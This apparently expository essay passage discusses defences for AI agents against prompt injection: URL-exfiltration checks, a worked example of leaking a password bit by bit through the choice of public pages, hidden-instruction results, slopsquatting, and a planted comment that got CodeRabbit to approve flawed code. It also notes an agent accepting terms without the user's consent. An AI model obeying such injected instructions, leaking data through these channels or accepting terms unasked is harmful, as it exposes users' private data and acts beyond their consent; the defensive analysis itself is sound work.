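According to *How OpenAI Prevents URL-Based Data Exfiltration in ChatGPT AI Agents*, the check tests whether the exact URL was already public, independently of the conversation. A URL that was already public probably doesn't contain the user's private data, while one that ends with a particular employee's street was almost certainly not public. The check doesn't depend on judging whether the email is honest or the site is reputable, which a good lie can cause a system to misjudge.

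If the email fools the model half the time and the check misses one request in ten, the attack succeeds 5% of the time (0.5 × 0.1). This assumes the two failures are unrelated, but an attacker who knows about the check will look for a request that passes it.

Checking the outgoing request also catches attacks that leave no trace in the model's reply. *Silent Egress* (2026) tested agents that automatically preview web addresses. Hidden instructions caused an unwanted request about 89% of the time, while the user saw a normal reply. Safety checks that read only the reply missed 95% of the successful attacks.

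An agent can leak a secret even if it opens only addresses that were already public, because its choice of address conveys information. An attacker could publish 1,024 harmless pages and persuade the agent to open the one that matches part of the secret. Each visit would reveal log2(1,024) = 10 bits. A random 16-character password has about 105 bits, so 11 visits would reveal it.

Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* suggests stopping an agent from opening the same address twice in a session. That would make the attack harder, but the attacker could publish a new set of pages for each visit. The attack would also require the agent to follow a long series of instructions correctly. In *Silent Egress*, splitting the stolen information across several requests cut one measure of successful leaks by 73%. Embrace The Red also notes that some OpenAI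 developers may not know about the check and may build features without it.

Limits of this kind work best when the harmful action is of a different type from the one the user requested. An agent that reads mail rarely needs to send home addresses to unknown sites. But when a dark pattern leads a shopping agent to buy the wrong air fryer, the harmful action is a purchase, which is the type of action the user requested. A spending limit would cap the loss but wouldn't prevent the mistake.

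Code review has a similar difficulty, because the harm comes from the verdict itself. The sink is the step that merges approved code, so the project can require a person's approval there. Alexopoulos and colleagues go further and suggest turning off automated security review for contributors the project has no reason to trust, since a false approval may reassure the people who decide whether to merge the code.

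### Passwords and package names

Ordinary software can make some of the choices that models make predictably, so fixing these doesn't require a more careful model. A standard random generator, for example, makes every 16-character password equally likely. An agent can run the generator, but it may write the password itself instead, as Claude Code did when asked to "suggest" one. A company can avoid depending on the wording of the request by having the setup program create the password and store it where the agent never sees it.

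Package names are harder to protect. Checking that a package exists in the registry before the agent installs it does not stop slopsquatting, because the attacker has already registered the invented name and the check passes.

A useful check must require something that an attacker can't easily create. A company could allow only packages on its own approved list, or block any package published in the last few months until a person has reviewed it. The first rule protects better but delays work whenever a programmer needs a package that isn't on the list. The second would stop a newly published malicious package, but not one that an attacker had published before the cutoff.

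### Helping people check

One way to reduce over-reliance, suggested by research on automated aids, is to have people decide before they see the machine's advice. *Trusting the Tool* cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which measures of this kind reduced over-reliance on AI. A code reviewer could record a verdict before opening the model's report, which would make it harder to adopt the report's conclusion without thinking. However, the reviewer would lose much of the time the model was supposed to save.

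The other idea is to make checking easy. Research that the same paper cites found that explanations from an AI can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer takes much less work than solving the problem alone. Safe Url's confirmation request is quite easy to check because it shows the user the information that is about to be sent. Most people can tell at a glance whether they want a stranger to have an employee's home address. A request to approve a long command is harder to check.

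Asking users for approval less often should also help. According to *How OpenAI Prevents URL-Based Data Exfiltration in ChatGPT AI Agents*, frequent false alarms train users to click through without thinking, which is one reason to let already public addresses load without asking. But the benefit is limited, since about 83% of testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command even when it appeared early in a session. Blocking an action that is almost never legitimate is safer than asking users to approve it.

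To test whether approval requests work better when limited to risky steps, researchers could ask one group to approve every step and another to approve only those the software flags as risky, then show both groups the same dangerous command. They should also count the harmful steps that the second group never sees because the software wrongly classified them as safe.

The restaurant's rule of passing unusual requests to a manager also depends on the manager paying attention. If a model passes on every third order, the manager will soon approve them without listening.

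### Which defences assume a human weakness

Deleting misleading text or blocking a request can work regardless of why the model would have made the mistake. In one attack on CodeRabbit, the tool searched a program for the name of a function that makes user input safe to display. The program never ran that function, but the attacker had put its name in a comment, so the search found it and CodeRabbit passed the code. A person who looked at the match would have seen that it was only a comment. Even so, deleting the description of the change was enough for CodeRabbit to catch the flaw, with the planted comment still in place.

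The origin of a bias matters more for remedies copied from psychology. *Trusting the Tool* tested the decide-first method, in which models gave a verdict on the code and then reconsidered it with the analysis tool's notes. This was the only method that helped the models use true notes, but it raised detection under false assurances by only 5 points. Wu and Nita-Rotaru tested a similar instruction, which told the detector to reach a verdict from the code alone before considering the comments. It also gave limited protection. Running the first analysis in a separate call, without the comments, worked much better.

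This is a reason to doubt that models and people over-rely on advice for the same reason. Deciding first makes people do work that they might otherwise skip. A model that does the same work can still be swayed if its input includes the false claim, so the presence of the claim seems to be what matters. The evidence is thin, though, because no study gave people and models the same task and the same remedy.

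In other cases, the behaviour seems more likely to have a human source. One agent tested by Cuvin and colleagues had read a warning about dark patterns before it reached a page of terms and conditions. It wrote, "Of course, nobody reads these, but I'll humor them," and accepted. This is a familiar human joke, and the agent may have learned the careless habit along with it. If so, training on examples of people who do read the terms might help, but a rule against accepting any terms without the user's consent would work wherever the habit came from.
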